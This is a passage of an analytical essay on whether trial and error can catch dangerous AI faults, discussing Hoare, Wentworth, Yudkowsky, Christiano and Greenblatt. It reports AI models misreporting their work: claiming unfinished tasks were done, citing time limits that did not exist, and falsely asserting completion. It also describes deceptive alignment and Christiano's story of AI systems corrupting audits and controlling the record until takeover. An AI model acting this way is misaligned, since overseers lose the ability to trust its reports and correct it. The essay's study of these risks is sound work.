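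Hoare credits ordinary engineering habits. Teams reviewed designs before they wrote code, tested the code severely, removed errors from products already in use, and built in more protection than they expected to need. He was surprised that removing errors one at a time helped so much, and compared it to swatting mosquitoes instead of draining the swamp. He suggests there may be two populations of bugs, a small one that causes failures almost at once and is soon found and fixed, and a much larger one that hardly ever causes failures.

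His arithmetic shows that this depends little on finding every fault. Suppose users report 100 new errors a year, each of which would recur only once in 5,000 years. The code must then contain about half a million such errors. If engineers fixed every one that appeared, they would need a thousand years to remove 100,000 of them and cut the error rate by 20%. Yet customers can live with the system, because most people use software in much the same few ways and seldom run the faulty code.

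The protective measures work without a diagnosis, which is a second reason for confidence. Some telephone systems ran programs that reset implausible records to safe values, which lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Others could restart so quickly that users hardly noticed and nobody bothered to record whether the software or the hardware had failed.

This history is good evidence that people can rely on very complicated systems they don't fully understand. But this works only if the rare faults are also mild, and nothing guarantees that. Hoare calls the two populations a conjecture. He warns that timing errors can lie hidden for many years and then cause a failure that costs many millions. He also warns that resetting a suspicious record, which is harmless in a telephone exchange, would be dangerous in air traffic control. He adds that the error rate often rises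 sharply again when a supplier delivers a new version.

### Problems that nobody sees

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, accepts that trial and error works in most technical fields. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he uses that success as a premise in an argument about where the danger lies:

1. If people can see an AI system's problems and keep working on them, they can probably fix them, or at least avoid making them worse.
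2. If AI does kill everyone, it will therefore probably be because something stopped people from seeing or fixing the problems.
3. People who want to prevent this should therefore concentrate on situations where trial and error breaks down.

The argument is conditional and doesn't establish how likely such situations are, so someone who thinks them very unlikely could accept every step and still be optimistic. Wentworth therefore adds several ways trial and error might break down.

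One is that people may reward hiding problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, so it fails silently, and customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks training on human ratings (RLHF) has the same effect, because it removes some problems that raters notice and favours whatever they tend to overlook. The AI doesn't need to be cunning for this to happen, so he expects it even in weak systems. The disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues is some evidence for this.

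People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator to power a house, gets a design that works perfectly, and shares the plans online. They never ask whether anyone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and ordinary tests wouldn't show whether that was possible. Asking a second AI for the right questions helps only if people can judge its answers. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who has never heard of gunpowder. If one adviser tells him that a powder will explode and another that it will let him see distant places, he can't tell who is right without learning a lot of chemistry or trying a dangerous experiment.

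Leaded petrol is his historical example of a slow failure. It made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed the damage that lead did to people over decades. But the example also counts against sharply dividing situations where trial and error works from those where it fails. The feedback came very late, after enormous harm, but people survived to act on it. Scientists identified the damage, and governments banned the fuel.

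Wentworth anticipates a similar objection, that large organisations hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He replies that wiping out humanity would have been hard with twentieth-century technology. If he is right, humanity has survived less because feedback was good than because the harm people could do was limited. A more powerful technology could remove that limit even if failures were no harder to see.

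### When there is no second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts that loss of protection at the centre of his case. His essay, MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that could come to be far more capable than people across most kinds of thinking. The part of his argument that bears on feedback runs roughly as follows:

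1. If an AI system is capable enough and its aims conflict with human survival, its first serious failure will kill everyone.
2. Developers must therefore make such a system safe before they first run it, using what they learned from weaker ones.
3. Some of its dangerous faults won't appear in weaker systems, or will return after a repair that seemed to work.
4. People can't make up for this by checking what the system produces, because its outputs take effect through a world too complicated for them to predict.
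5. Developers are therefore unlikely to succeed with anything like their present methods.

The fourth step concerns what a reviewer can do before approval. A reviewer can check a citation against an existing record, but to check a plan they have to foresee how people, markets and machines will react to it. Yudkowsky argues that a person could foresee all the effects of an AI's plan only if the AI were much weaker than people in that field. He compares the reviewer to someone from the thirteenth century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner but can't work out why cold air would come from it, because they don't know the relevant physics.

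For the third step, he considers an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this fault is typical in how early it appears as systems grow more capable, about half of the other dangerous faults would first appear after a system had begun to deceive, when observation is least reliable. That estimate assumes ignorance about the order in which faults appear, and he has no measurements to support it. He also thinks some faults can't arise earlier. An AI can't act on a real chance to overpower its developers until it has one, and a laboratory imitation of that chance may teach it only how to behave in the laboratory.

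Researchers could try to deliberately produce the later faults early. Yudkowsky grants that this might help, but says they would have to predict the right faults, create them in a realistic form, and find repairs that still worked in the more powerful system. He doesn't think the task is impossible in principle, and expects people would manage it with a hundred years and the chance to retry after every disaster.

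Unlike Wentworth's, his argument works even if the failure is perfectly visible, because nobody would be left to learn from it. But it depends on stronger premises. The first step requires a system that can go from its first serious failure to total control before anyone can stop it. The third requires that lessons from weaker systems carry over badly to stronger ones, which he supports mainly with general reasoning and an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave many descendants, but once they became intelligent enough, they invented contraception.

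### When every repair succeeds

In a 2021 story, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, described a slower catastrophe with no single fatal experiment. AI systems gradually take over factories, investment, auditing and defence, and their work becomes too complicated for people to understand, so people judge it by its results.

Early failures surface and lead to sensible repairs. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, so developers penalise any investment that later proves fraudulent. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors, so developers train on the corrected accounts. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the drones can corrupt the messages leaving it, so the army adds satellites and other sources of information. Each repair works, and for years people really are safer and richer.

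The reasoning behind the story is roughly this:

1. People can't follow the work itself, so they reward systems for results that they can measure.
2. After each failure they add better measurements and penalise whatever those measurements would have caught.
3. The systems therefore get better at avoiding anything that people would ever record as a failure.
4. Inventing a new kind of measurement takes human understanding, which grows far more slowly than the automated economy.
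5. Eventually the most reliable way to keep the record clean is to control the record, and the systems can do so without leaving a trace in it.

By the end, machines have built most of the sensors and AI systems interpret most of the data. People still get warnings but can no longer tell which ones are false alarms. The last failure is sudden, and no report of it reaches anyone who could act.

The story challenges the hindsight feedback that Liang and colleagues tested, because its characters already judge systems by late outcomes and correct their mistakes. They lose because late outcomes still have to be measured, and a system that runs the inspectors might alter what they report. A chatbot that sells televisions can't alter whether a set has an 8K screen.

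Christiano did not offer the story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder and society more competent than he expected. He thought it unlikely that every system would learn such a natural extension of its training goal, and he expected people to have more time to find a solution. The story's pace matters a great deal, because the fourth step fails if people, perhaps with the help of trustworthy AI, can invent new checks as fast as the economy changes.

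### What weaker systems can teach

Despite that story, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is far too pessimistic about learning from experiments. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that could be fatal, but thinks they can learn more than a little before then. Yudkowsky does say that weaker systems can provide a lot of information, so the two differ mainly over how much of that information will still apply later.

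The case for learning from weaker systems, drawn mostly from Christiano's reply, has the following steps:

1. Developers improve AI gradually and keep training it as it improves, so a system that could cause a disaster will have predecessors that were slightly less capable.
2. Those predecessors will share many of its faults, and they will fail at a cost that people can bear.
3. Researchers can study these failures, create others on purpose, and test repairs on each new generation.
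4. AI systems will themselves speed up this research before they are capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous.
5. People therefore have a reasonable chance of repairing the dangerous faults before those faults can do irreversible harm.

Christiano supports the first step mainly by arguing that training selects for impressive performance. An AI that concealed its abilities to wait for a better opportunity would score worse than one that used them, so training would tend to remove it. He concludes that before any system can build revolutionary technology, people will have seen other systems do something only slightly less impressive. He also rejects the analogy to evolution, because nobody was steering natural selection, and thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison. If people had bred humans for friendliness over many generations and watched the results, he thinks those humans would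 quite likely be friendly.

Christiano replies that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. If they fail to solve it, they may never see the other problems, but they will already have lost. If they solve it, they can observe the other problems normally. So the fact that deception would hide other faults doesn't by itself make success much less likely.

He also doubts that people would be helpless reviewers. He argues that in almost every field of research and development, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Invented citations fit this claim well, misread precedents less well, and the example of the lord and his gunpowder not at all. The claim is probably right for most engineering, but Yudkowsky worries about the plans that aren't much easier to check than to devise.

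The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days fits the optimistic account. It showed the same general fault that is central to Christiano's story, learning to please people instead of helping them. In this case the fault appeared early and did harm that society could easily absorb, and developers learned something about the fault's cause.

The connection between the first two steps seems the weakest. Training penalises an AI for hiding what it can do, because hidden ability earns no reward, but it doesn't penalise it in the same way for hiding what it would do in a different situation. An AI could display all its skills, behave well whenever people are watching, and earn full reward. Gradual progress therefore gives good reason to expect early signs of dangerous abilities, but weaker reason to expect them for dangerous aims.

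Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI takeover could be abrupt, and that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment. He notes that in most engineering, failure forces people to abandon a bad method, but with AI that pressure may come too late. He also points out that some bad actions have no recognisable consequences for many years, by which time the world may be too complicated for people to judge. He concludes that this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not so much harder for science. The information may exist, but companies may have little reason to stop and use it.

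### Work that looks better than it is

The optimistic case depends on early failures being easy enough to see and repair, and some recent observations bear on whether they are. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He often ran them unsupervised for long periods on tasks that were very difficult or hard to check. He found that they tended to exaggerate what they had done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished.

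In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks, make it possible to interrupt those tasks, and test the result. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt tasks and tested nothing. The existing tests passed, but only because they still ran the old code. In its summary, the model presented the partial change as a way to keep the program compatible with earlier versions. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had made the change he requested, it admitted it hadn't.

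He reports the same pattern elsewhere. An AI asked to set up some computers ran a script that failed, then told him the job was done. Another AI wrote questions meant to take several steps of reasoning, but included the answer to an intermediate step in the question text. It showed a neat sample without comment, then identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether anything was wrong.

AI reviewers caught many of these problems but not all. Greenblatt says they were much more likely to miss cheating unless he told them which kind to look for, and occasionally missed it even then. Some accepted the misleading descriptions that came with the work. When he ran several attempts at a task in parallel, those that cheated could look better to a reviewer even though they had achieved less. In one such task, he asked a model to combine several approaches, one of which was blatantly cheating. The model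 mentioned this only when he asked, after he had wasted time on the result.

His attempts to stop the model from finishing early amount to a small debug-and-patch cycle. He told the model to be thorough, but it often didn't comply. He added a checklist and then a separate reviewer, and the model excused unfinished work by citing time limits that didn't exist. Next he required the model to state that it had completed everything before it could stop, and it sometimes stated this falsely. More changes, including a planning agent that reassigned the missing work, mostly fixed the problem, but the system became slower and produced bloated work. When he moved to Opus 4.6, the most thorough version of the checklist wasted so much time that it seemed to do more harm than good.

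These are one researcher's observations, without a controlled comparison or a systematic count. Greenblatt stresses that his way of using AI is unusual and makes such behaviour more common, and he expects much less of it when a programmer works closely with the model on ordinary tasks. He often couldn't tell whether a model had misled him or lacked the skill to notice its own mistake. He guesses that training had rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that were hard to grade, and he doesn't think they were sabotaging his work or pursuing a hidden plan.

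Both sides can use his account. The failures were frequent but did little harm, direct questions to the models usually revealed them, and a single user found ways to contain most of them. Greenblatt estimates about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear, on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for these. But he thinks it very likely to persist where even experts disagree about what good work looks like. He also suspects that AI's apparent usefulness is improving faster than its actual usefulness. If so, developers will first fix the failures that customers notice, and may take the lack of further complaints as a sign that they have removed the cause. He warns that stronger versions of the same tendency could lead an AI to tamper with later checks on its work, much as in Christiano's story.

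### Whether warnings come first

Most people in this debate accept that developers will find and fix many faults in AI systems by using them. They disagree about whether the dangerous faults will first produce frequent, harmless failures, and whether a system would hide those failures.

Suppose a fault causes ten failures a week at random, and one in a thousand is irreversible. The rest are minor, and only some of them surface. People learn of the fault when the first minor failure surfaces. They might then either withdraw the system at once or keep using it for the eight weeks it takes to repair. The chance of an irreversible failure before they withdraw or repair the system is as follows.

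| Minor failures that surface | System withdrawn at once | System in use until the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1% | 9% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 54% |
| None | Certain eventually | Certain eventually |

If half of the minor failures surface, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the slow repair, and a company can avoid that risk by withdrawing the system promptly. If only one in a thousand surfaces, a disaster is about as likely as a warning to come first, so even an instant response leaves about a 50% chance of disaster. The last row also covers a fault that causes no minor failures, or one whose minor failures people trace to the wrong cause and so repair in the wrong place.

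Yudkowsky expects the most important faults to fall in that last row. Christiano thinks researchers can move many of them up the table by deliberately provoking failures, but his doubts about institutions apply to the middle column. That column assumes a company will withdraw a profitable product over a minor failure, while the product works well for almost everyone and competitors still sell theirs.

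The calculation also assumes that failures come in random order, with the seriousness of a failure unrelated to how likely the system is to let it show. That is reasonable for a coding error or an invented citation. It would be wrong for a system that could tell harmless occasions from decisive ones and behaved badly only on the decisive ones. Present evidence doesn't settle whether training will produce such a system. Greenblatt's models usually admitted their failures when he asked, which suggests that they were not hiding them in this way. But they had little to gain by waiting, so their admissions are weak evidence about a more capable system that had more to gain.
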